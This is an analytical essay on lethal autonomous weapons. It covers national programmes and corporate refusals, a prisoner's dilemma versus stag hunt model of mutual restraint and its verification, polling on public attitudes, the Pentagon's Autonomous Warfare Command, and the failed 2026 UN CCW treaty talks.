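Sun argues that China draws companies into military work with incentives rather than orders. The state designates a promising company, cuts its taxes, steers university buyers towards it and appoints its founder to a standards committee alongside defence firms. Unitree reported 75.9 million yuan in tax incentives for the first nine months of 2025, about 7 percent of its revenue. Such tax breaks explain why a company would avoid offending the government, but they are weaker evidence that incentives turn a company into an arms supplier, because China gives many of the same breaks to high-tech firms that have nothing to do with the military.

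Unitree did not mention military uses in the prospectus for its share offering, and it listed in Shanghai on August 19, 2026, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of a newer Unitree machine had appeared in drills in Mongolia, but this trade-press report needs confirmation. Kharon links Unitree to the maker of the Robot Wolf only through a third company that has agreements with both, which is weak evidence of military work. The pledge has failed to keep weapons off Unitree's robots, though nobody has shown that Unitree armed one itself.

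### Russia and Ukraine

Russian companies have less room to refuse than Chinese ones. A July 2022 law forbids them to turn down state contracts for military operations abroad, and a March 2022 law punishes statements that "discredit" the armed forces. The Russian government itself accepts little restraint. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that it blocked formal treaty negotiations throughout the November 2026 talks.

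The main evidence that Russia has fielded an autonomous weapon is the V2U drone, and most of the evidence about the drone comes from Ukrainian military intelligence. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming, but it also had wreckage to examine. Its specialists reported finding an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer for robots, on a Chinese-made board. Such a module can run image recognition without a radio link, but finding one doesn't show whether Russian crews let the drone choose its own targets, which depends on the software and the orders. A supplier's consent matters little for this kind of weapon, because Nvidia sells Jetson modules to robot makers around the world and resellers can pass them on.

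Ukraine has the strongest case against restraint. A larger neighbour invaded it, and Russian jammers often cut the link between a Ukrainian pilot and a drone just before impact. With last-stage guidance, the pilot locks on to a target and software completes the attack if the signal fails. CSIS published estimates in 2025 that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. The estimates are not trial results, but even half that improvement would save many drones and expose fewer crews to return fire.

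A ban based on either the Pentagon's or the ICRC's definition would let Ukraine keep this benefit. A ban is harder to justify when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen any target, or when the army runs short of pilots. Only a drone that searches for targets itself would then work, and Ukraine can reasonably ask why it should do without one while Russia develops its own. One reason is that a drone that misidentifies a vehicle may well kill Ukrainians, because Ukraine mostly fights on its own territory and both armies use the same Soviet-designed tanks and similar civilian trucks.

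It is uncertain whether Ukraine has used such drones, though last-stage guidance is far better documented. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked targets without a human operator on a small scale. Stanciuc reports that campaigners at the 2026 talks said armies had tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza. Neither claim is enough to establish that Ukraine has used them, because a drone maker benefits from looking advanced and campaigners benefit from showing that the danger is already here.

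Few Ukrainian arms companies would want to refuse their own army, and martial law would let the state requisition what it needed. The clearest refusal in the war in Ukraine came from the Chinese drone maker DJI, which suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. Both armies kept buying them through resellers and volunteers. McFaul and Bresnick have since found PLA tenders for DJI drones, and DJI has announced no comparable suspension in China.

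### Israel, Turkey and South Korea

Israel was building and exporting autonomous weapons before most countries began discussing them. State-owned Israel Aerospace Industries sold the radar-hunting Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. In the mid-2000s Israel dropped plans to upgrade China's Harpys under pressure from the United States, which objected to the customer, not to the weapon's autonomy.

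The better-documented systems in Gaza are decision-support systems. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The army denies that it lets a machine identify targets and says analysts check targets independently. If +972 is right, the practice raises most of the concerns about autonomous weapons but falls outside both definitions.

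The most famous allegation of an autonomous attack concerns Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya. The case is good evidence that such a weapon was on the market by 2020, but the evidence that it attacked autonomously is weak. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The wording doesn't establish which of them made a given attack, and "remotely" suggests an operator. The panel described how the makers had programmed the munition, but it didn't publish data showing which mode the crews had used or say that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. The maker, STM, which the Turkish state controls, has a commercial interest in advertising advanced autonomy and a political interest in denying that anyone used it.

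In South Korea, outsiders changed a research institution's stated policy. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers abroad announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading science university, because it had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Within days, KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The researchers ended the boycott, although the centre stayed open. They had leverage over KAIST because a university depends on foreign colleagues, whereas Hanwha depends on the South Korean army.

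Stanciuc cites diplomats who said that all three governments resisted binding rules in November 2026. Israel and Turkey control the companies that make the Harpy and the Kargu-2, so in practice neither company could refuse a use without its government's agreement.

### Europe

European companies are freer to refuse, but European law gives them little guidance about when they should. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers said international law was the better place to regulate AI in the use of lethal force, but international law still has no specific rule on autonomous weapons after the November 2026 talks. A European company that sells software for sorting job applications may therefore face stricter AI rules than one that sells software for selecting tanks as targets, although the law of armed conflict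 still binds the army that uses the targeting software.

France has renounced some autonomous weapons on its own. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems that can change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under conditions. Like China, France renounces a weapon that hardly any general would want, though its definition, unlike China's, doesn't also require the weapon to kill indiscriminately.

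Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, is one of Europe's most prominent new arms makers and has supplied thousands of strike drones for Ukraine. It says that it works for democracies, which is a clearer limit than any it sets on its technology. When it introduced the HX-2 drone in December 2024, it said that the drone could search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, while a human would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. By accepting "on the loop", Helsing permits weapons that are autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, and the operator can't stop one when jamming cuts the link. Outsiders can't check whether a Ukrainian unit keeps the human in the loop or on it.

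### What a company's silence shows

A German or American supplier can safely state limits on military work, so one that accepts such work without stating any has probably decided that it doesn't need them or that they would lose it too much business. Stating limits is not safe in Russia, and a company's silence there is almost no evidence of what its managers think.

China's position is less clear, because its companies have publicly refused some things. DeepSeek and Zhipu barred military use by everyone, Unitree joined an international pledge, and DJI stopped sales to two foreign countries at war. But none of them singled out the PLA, and no Chinese company has publicly turned it down as Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. Chinese companies seem to have been able to object to military use in general, at least until the end of 2024, but objecting to use by the PLA would be far riskier.

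Chinese companies also have reasons to stay silent that have nothing to do with consent. In March 2025 China tightened its rules on what anyone may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that Unitree could not lawfully disclose how the PLA uses its robots even if it knew. Under American policy, a company that admits to military sales may also lose access to American chips and customers. Sun writes that the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, while Kharon describes the listing as brief. Unitree would have a commercial reason to make its denials whether or not they were true.

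A company's own conduct is better evidence of what it refuses than its statements are. A contractor can build a command system on DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, so the tender doesn't show that DeepSeek agreed to anything. If DeepSeek's engineers adapted the model or kept it running for the army, that would be much stronger evidence of consent.

A private refusal in China could also go unnoticed, because the PLA has many other suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, with state-owned firms and research institutions still in the lead. If one company declined to bid, another would appear in the award notice. Researchers may soon have even less evidence, since Probasco and colleagues report that the tenders they studied are no longer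 accessible online.

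## Why does restraint in one country give way to competition with others?

A government that forgoes autonomous weapons risks losing a war to a rival that fields them. It can reasonably take that risk if the weapons would give the rival little advantage, or if it would discover the rival's cheating soon enough to respond. It is unlikely to discover cheating that early, because an army can switch a drone to choosing its own targets without changing anything an inspector would see.

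### The security dilemma

Suppose American planners learn that a Chinese army unit wants software to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. They can't tell whether people or the software will pick the targets, so they fund a similar system as a precaution. Chinese planners can't tell whether the American system is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so they speed up their own work. Both countries have spent money and become less safe, even if neither meant to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950.

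Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence. By that standard, a ship's anti-missile gun should cause little alarm, since it mainly threatens missiles. A loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles should cause more, because an army can use it either to defend a border or to invade.

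Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons also make wars easier to start. When machines replace soldiers, an attacking government loses fewer of its own people and faces less political backlash. They expect more small conflicts between well-matched rivals, which could grow into large ones. Remotely piloted drones already spare soldiers, but an army can launch many more drones if each one doesn't need a pilot.

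### Two versions of the choice

In a simple model, two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to field autonomous weapons or forgo them. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and a higher number is better. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B forgoes | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fields** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

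If B holds back, A gets 5 by fielding the weapons and 3 by holding back too. If B fields them, A gets 1 by fielding them and 0 by holding back. A does better by fielding them in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both states therefore field the weapons and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The second table differs only in the payoff for fielding alone, which falls from 5 to 2:

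| | B forgoes | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fields** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each state now does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can last without punishment for cheating. But it still requires trust, because with these numbers A should forgo the weapons only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If being the only one without them were a disaster, worth −2 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 75 percent sure. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still field the weapons because each fears that the other will.

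Which table applies depends on how much a state gains by being the only one with the weapons. The gain may be large where jamming cuts radio links, because drones that search for their own targets can keep attacking while enemy drones that rely on those links cannot. The gain is smaller if the drones often hit decoys or the wrong vehicle, or if the other side can copy them within weeks. Allies and voters may also punish a state for going first.

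The reason probably varies by weapon. Drones that hunt tanks under heavy jamming look like a prisoner's dilemma, at least for armies already at war. Machines that could open fire during a standoff between nuclear powers are closer to a stag hunt, since neither government wants a software fault to start a war. Governments may also misread each other. A state that would hold back if its rival did will field the weapons if it believes its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma.

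### How long can cheating stay hidden?

If the rivals faced the prisoner's dilemma only once, both would field the weapons. But they face it again every year, so each can threaten to respond to cheating. Suppose both start by holding back, and each will field the weapons permanently once it catches the other. Whether this threat works depends on five quantities:

- T, the temptation, is a state's payoff per period while it fields the weapons and its rival doesn't.
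- R, the reward, is its payoff per period when both hold back.
- P, the punishment, is its payoff per period when both field them.
- δ (delta) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- n is the number of periods a cheater enjoys before its rival responds.

A state that always holds back gets R in every period. Later periods count for less, so the total is R/(1−δ). A cheater gets T for n periods and P from then on:

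value of cheating = [T(1 − δ^n) + P·δ^n] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^n) + P·δ^n. Rearranging gives the condition for mutual restraint:

δ^n ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the first table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Let δ be 0.9. Holding back is then worth 30 in total. If cheating stays hidden for six periods, δ^n is about 0.53 and cheating is worth 28.7, so restraint holds. If it stays hidden for seven, δ^n is about 0.48 and cheating is worth 30.9, so restraint fails.

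The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. If the weapons are less useful, so that T is 4, restraint survives a delay of ten periods. If the government cares less about the future, so that δ is 0.8, restraint survives a delay of only three. With δ at 0.9, a period is the time it takes for a government's concern about the future to fall by a tenth. That might be a year in peacetime, but a government that fears defeat within months may discount a single month as steeply. The six-period limit would then be six months instead of six years.

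The delay also includes the time the rival needs to respond after it finds out. Software can shorten this time, because an army that owns similar drones and has already tested an autonomous mode could switch it on within days. A government can therefore reduce the delay by doing the research without fielding the weapons, but its rival may find it hard to distinguish this readiness from cheating.

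The model leaves out false accusations, which makes restraint look easier to sustain. If one side mistakes a piloted drone for an autonomous one and responds by fielding autonomous drones of its own, restraint collapses even though nobody cheated.

### What an inspector could see

An inspector might find a camera, a processor, a radio and a warhead in an autonomous drone, but a piloted drone with last-stage guidance needs the same parts. The two differ in their software, which an army could replace the day after the inspection. Few armies would let a rival read that software, because it would show the rival how to fool the drone.

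Even with full access to a weapon's neural network, including every parameter, an inspector might not know what it would attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing approaches to governing autonomous weapons were mostly designed for fixed, rule-based systems, while the workings of modern AI are hard to interpret. Without other evidence, cheating could stay hidden until a war, which may be far more than six periods away.

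A treaty could require armies to record their engagements, including who selected each target, when, and what the sensors showed. To protect its secrets, an army could keep the records itself and give an outside body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if someone edits the record. After a suspicious strike, the army would open the record and the outside body would check it against the code. This might shorten the delay from years to weeks for strikes the army had recorded.

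But a cheating army could leave a strike out of its records, or have an officer press a button that did nothing. A one-way drone also destroys its memory on impact, and it can't transmit its record first if jamming has cut the link, which is when autonomous targeting is most useful. Records are better for helping an honest government prove its restraint than for catching a dishonest one. Such proof would help a lot in a stag hunt, where the main obstacle is a lack of trust.

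Inspectors could also investigate after incidents, using wreckage, video and witnesses, but they may be slow. The UN panel on the alleged Kargu-2 attacks reported only the following year and did not establish which mode the crews had used. In peacetime there may be nothing to investigate, because an army can field autonomous drones for years without firing one.

Still, a cheater can't choose when an accident will expose it. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same in every period. With the numbers above, restraint survives if that chance is at least one in nine, even though discovery could then take nine periods on average, longer than the seven-period delay that made cheating worthwhile. The cheater could count on those seven periods, but now it might lose its advantage almost at once. Investigations can therefore deter cheating even when they usually come late, as long as they reach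 a clear answer.

The third remedy is to limit features of an attack that outsiders can observe, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A cap on search time is the easiest to check, because a drone with a 20-minute battery can't search for six hours. Wreckage and phone videos could reveal within days that munitions had spread beyond a permitted area. Limits on targets are harder to enforce, because a video of a drone chasing a man on foot shows what it attacked but not whether a pilot was steering it.

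Together these measures might cut the delay for wartime use to weeks or months. They would do much less about weapons that an army fields in peacetime and saves for the first week of a war, which is the case defence ministries worry about most.

### Why a company's refusal buys no concession

In the repeated game, each state holds back only as long as its rival does. Anthropic's refusal didn't depend on China's restraint. The company would have dropped its limit if its models had become reliable enough, but not because China had fielded autonomous weapons, and it didn't ask China for anything in return. If the refusal weakened American forces at all, China would have benefited without having to restrain itself.

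A company also has nothing to bargain with. Amodei couldn't promise that the Pentagon would hold back, and he couldn't inspect a Chinese drone unit. A president could promise American restraint and negotiate for inspections. The government could even adopt a supplier's limit as national policy and offer to keep it if China did the same. Instead, the Pentagon punished the supplier, and Chinese planners who followed the dispute presumably gave that more weight than Anthropic's terms.

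A company's refusal can also pass the work to a less careful supplier. A state that holds back may give its rival an advantage, but it doesn't transfer its work to anyone else. The payoffs in both tables depend on what the two militaries field, not on who supplied it, so they change little when one replaceable supplier drops out.

### Do rivals really drive these programmes?

The argument that competition makes restraint impossible depends on the weapons helping the army that fields them. Commanders have reasons to doubt that they do, whatever their rivals do. An unreliable drone may kill their own troops, strike across a border and widen a war, or keep attacking after a ceasefire because nobody can order it to stop.

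The United States has another reason for caution because, as Gallego warned Hegseth, it could lose the use of allied bases after an accident. A state that fights mainly near its own borders has less to lose by angering an ally. The two rivals' payoffs may therefore differ, with one in a stag hunt and the other in a prisoner's dilemma.

These reasons for caution weaken as the technology improves, and a losing army may accept a drone that works only half the time.

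Rival programmes may also have little influence on each other. The Chinese military wants automation partly to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers, and Ukraine wants drones that can work through jamming. Manufacturers want contracts, and officers want larger budgets. In an arms race, each programme would speed up or slow down in response to the other. Programmes that grow at the same time may instead both be responding to cheaper processors.

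If rivals' programmes don't respond to each other, a government can hold back without worrying that it is dropping out of a race. But it might still lose a war to a better-armed rival, and it couldn't expect its restraint to slow that rival down. Treaty supporters therefore can't rely too heavily on this objection, because it weakens the case for reciprocal limits as well as the case for racing.

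### How voters react when rivals go first

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published survey experiments on how Americans' opinions of autonomous weapons depend on context. Some respondents were given no background, while others read a scenario, such as one in which the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. With no scenario, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) says that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz later told students that moral qualms tend to go away once people hear that adversaries are deploying the technology,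 according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons. In *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she criticised Horowitz's experiments for testing only scenarios that favoured the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also pointed out that half the respondents stayed strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. Horowitz agreed that bad news about the weapons would probably increase opposition, and said he had claimed only that opinion depends on context. His respondents were a convenience sample, so the percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

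Later polls showed the same shift. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent supported developing AI for warfare, and 45 percent did if adversaries were developing it. Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Support for autonomous AI weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent if other nations developed them first, and opposition fell from 48 to 32 percent, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the poll covered 3,128 adults and that the share who strongly supported the weapons roughly doubled to 25 percent.

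Fear of an enemy may be only part of the explanation. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons also rose when people learned that allies were developing them. News about other countries did not change support for global limits, so many people evidently want both a treaty and for their country to keep up. A 2025 University of Maryland survey gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against a treaty ban with an agency to enforce it. It found that 74 percent favoured working towards one, down from 81 percent a year earlier.

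The main European figure from 2026 comes from a Dynata poll in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similarly strong support in France and Germany, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, sponsored the poll. It also co-sponsored a New York forum in September at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin, according to its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The sponsor's position doesn't make the result false, but a question about controlling AI weapons is easy to say yes to, and support might be lower for a treaty that bound Britain and not Russia.

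*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an academic survey in which Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Britain, France and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the least support in every country. But Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI overall. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because some of them wanted protection against an enemy's AI. The survey recorded attitudes at a single time, so it can't show that distrust caused the support.

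Voters with these views would punish a government for fielding autonomous weapons first but mostly forgive it for fielding them second. In the tables, that lowers the payoff for fielding alone and barely changes the payoff for matching a rival, which moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. Public opposition can therefore help two democracies sustain mutual restraint, but it is unlikely to restrain one country for long after its rival has fielded the weapons. It has no effect on secret fielding. It also depends on what voters believe about the rival, so a government that wants the weapons can weaken the opposition by announcing, correctly or not, that the other side already has them.

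In a 2026 poll of Americans by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, 49 percent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 percent favoured developing and deploying them (ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026)). In a separate question, 71 percent agreed that the country should do the research to defend itself, even if it chose not to deploy the weapons.

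Reliability affects opinion too. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that the risk of accidents was the concern most strongly associated with attitudes, among those tested. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support but the enemy's identity had no significant effect. People seem to care more about whether a rival has the weapons than about whom their own army would use them against.

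### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The newest evidence on whether rivals drive American policy is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. He said it would "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). A four-star officer will lead it, and Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a separate military service.

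*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He concluded from Ukraine that an army needs a system built to adapt quickly rather than one winning type of drone. He wanted to combine buying weapons with using them, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could learn from each other. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the command as a remedy for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

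The November 30 memo that set the command's deadlines added an economic reason, "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Hegseth had made the same point by naming the planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English archers beat a larger French army in heavy armour.

Rivals get little direct mention in the remarks that Vincent quotes, none of which names a Chinese or Russian programme. Hegseth did speak of achieving "technological and military dominance", which implies rivals, but he was talking about Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare. Elon Musk and Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey, who will help lead that study, both run companies that could profit from its conclusions.

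A speech is weak evidence of motive, and Pentagon officials have said elsewhere that competitors might compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. But the stated reasons for the command suggest that it would still be needed if China promised to forgo such weapons, because cheap drones would still destroy expensive tanks and the Pentagon would still buy equipment too slowly. The command could also meet most of its goals without drones that choose their own targets, by using piloted drones and last-stage guidance, so a treaty on autonomous targeting needn't threaten its existence.

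The Pentagon is also making the command hard to reverse. It is creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare and plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo Vincent reports on. Once thousands of officers have built careers on these weapons, a president will find it harder to trade the weapons away in negotiations.

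The command could provoke rivals even if they didn't inspire it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the announcement within hours. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it said the Pentagon wants to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. A Chinese planner can read the budget figures and the command's name in that report, but has no way to learn whether an American operator will choose each target.

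## What would a treaty prohibit, and why did the UN talks stop short of one in 2026?

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. In September 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on an outline of such rules, but on November 21 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision, and Russia objected even to the word "negotiate". The United States also resisted binding rules. By then the outline was weak, because most of what it would forbid is already illegal.

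### The two tiers

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting all others in four ways. Armies could aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would have to limit the duration, area and scale of each use, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

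The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), open to any party, worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The December 18, 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), keeps the two tiers but puts much less in the first. It would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise can't be used lawfully. It would also prohibit any use whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict). IHL already forbids all of this. The draft does not ban targeting people.

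The second tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States "should" secure it through several measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without a person, for example by learning as it flies.
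- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables or destroys itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Treaties normally use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so an army could ignore these "should" measures without breaking the rules. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the stricter November 2024 text prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later, the draft only stated that such control "is needed".

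### One drone under the draft

In a hypothetical attack, a commander launches a loitering munition at ten square kilometres of front line. It has a 40-minute battery and a program that recognises tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Jamming cuts the radio link after two minutes, and the drone then searches by itself. If it finds one of these vehicles, it dives at it; otherwise, it disarms itself and crashes.

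The draft covers this drone because the drone identifies, selects and attacks a target without an operator. The commander's decision to look for armour doesn't change that, since the draft expressly includes weapons whose target parameters a person has set.

Whether the first tier bans the attack depends on where it happens. If civilians left the area months ago, the commander can anticipate what the drone will hit. The commander would find that much harder to claim over a town with tracked farm machinery, armoured ambulances and crews trying to surrender, and the same drone might be illegal there. The commander would judge this first, and the army's own lawyers would judge it later.

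The drone meets most of the second tier's requirements. Its target type, search time and area are limited, and it can attack only once. It doesn't need a working radio link, because the draft accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to a recall order. This is a large concession to an army under heavy jamming. Under the draft, "human control" means that a person sets the limits before launch and answers for the result, but nobody has to approve the strike.

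Suppose an engineer retrains the program to recognise soldiers on foot. The ICRC's proposal would ban this version. The draft would only discourage it, by recommending that targets be military objects. The twenty munitions that hunt for armour over an inhabited district for six hours are also hard to judge, because the draft sets no maximum for hours, square kilometres or attacks. An army could set a six-hour limit and say that it had limited the duration.

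Some suppliers have accepted contract clauses that allow "any lawful use". A treaty that only recommended limits wouldn't make the uses it discourages unlawful, so these clauses would still allow them. A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove that use from every such contract with a government that joined the treaty, without any company having to refuse it.

The experts changed the definition in September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, according to a United Nations transcript of the September 4 session. The definition therefore covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would fall under it even if the manufacturer sold it as a piloted drone. This approach is sensible because autonomy can be a software setting.

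The chair also read the phrase "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon does, so a swarm sent to attack one identified tank formation would apparently fall outside the definition. He didn't say whether this would still hold if the formation scattered before the swarm arrived.

### The case for relying on existing law

Russia explained its position in September, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference that the CCW holds about every five years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Russia's view that the law of armed conflict fully applies to weapons that use AI. Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control.

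The argument for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics often admit. A commander who sends an unpredictable drone into a crowded town already breaks the law. The law's general duties also still apply as technology changes, while a rule written around today's image recognition might forbid a better weapon in ten years.

The United States would rather clarify the existing rules than write new ones. It told the same meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how those rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed a multi-year mandate, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice, which it said would also build confidence between states. India said that the technology is changing rapidly and that a framework shouldn't stigmatise it or impede legitimate research.

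Both governments have also argued that autonomy can spare civilians. Suppose an armoured company is parked at the edge of a village. Artillery might fire dozens of shells at it, and many would miss. Ten drones that recognise tanks could destroy the company with far fewer explosions near the houses. A drone also has no crew to endanger by holding fire, so its programmers can have it break off whenever the target is uncertain. If the weapons work this well, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

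Treaty supporters reply that a general duty leaves each army to decide too much for itself. Austria warned the September meeting of "a myriad of national approaches". Countries ban careless driving but also set speed limits, because drivers disagree about what is careful, and with a limit they know in advance how fast they may drive. Voluntary guidelines help armies that already want to be careful but do little to reassure their enemies.

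The claim that definitions are premature has become harder to defend because the United States itself praised the September definition as flexible and clear. That definition is provisional, but states can also revise the definitions in a treaty.

The supporters' reply on civilians is stronger for attacks on tanks than for attacks on people. Both the draft and the ICRC's proposal would let an army use accurate drones against the armoured company if it kept within their limits. But the ICRC's proposal would ban a drone that attacks individual soldiers, even if it endangered bystanders less than a mortar does. To defend that ban, supporters have to argue that a machine can't recognise surrender or injury well enough, or that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person.

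The humanitarian argument also depends on the drones being reliable, but the United States and Russia reportedly had a reliability requirement removed from the September text. They could answer that national testing rules, such as the Pentagon's directive, already cover reliability, and that if a treaty required weapons to be "predictable", every malfunction would be alleged to violate it. That is a fair answer for countries that test their weapons thoroughly.

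Singapore raised perhaps the hardest objection for treaty supporters to answer. It said a treaty without the states that have significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective".

### From the first mandate to the September report

The CCW is a framework whose rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon. One bans blinding lasers, and the newest, from 2003, covers unexploded munitions and other remnants of war. According to Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, consensus began as an aim and gradually became a requirement for the parties to act.

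In November 2013 the parties decided to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began in 2014. The formal expert group first met in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Its last mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). This wording allowed treaty supporters and opponents to work on the same text without first settling whether it would be binding.

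The group then met for ten days a year. Before the final year, Liu wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the main disputes were over human control and how to define the weapons, and doubted that treaty negotiations would begin before 2027. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

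The final report of the UN talks is dated Friday, September 4, but the parties finished early on Saturday, after the chair had proposed that they "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to the law of armed conflict, where earlier drafts referred to all international law.

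At the September meeting, several governments objected to other omissions. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modifications. Brazil said the report fell short of recognising the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers existing law. In the December draft, that ban determined whether the armour-hunting drone could fly over a town. Existing law might still forbid the flight, but the outline no longer spells out the ban.

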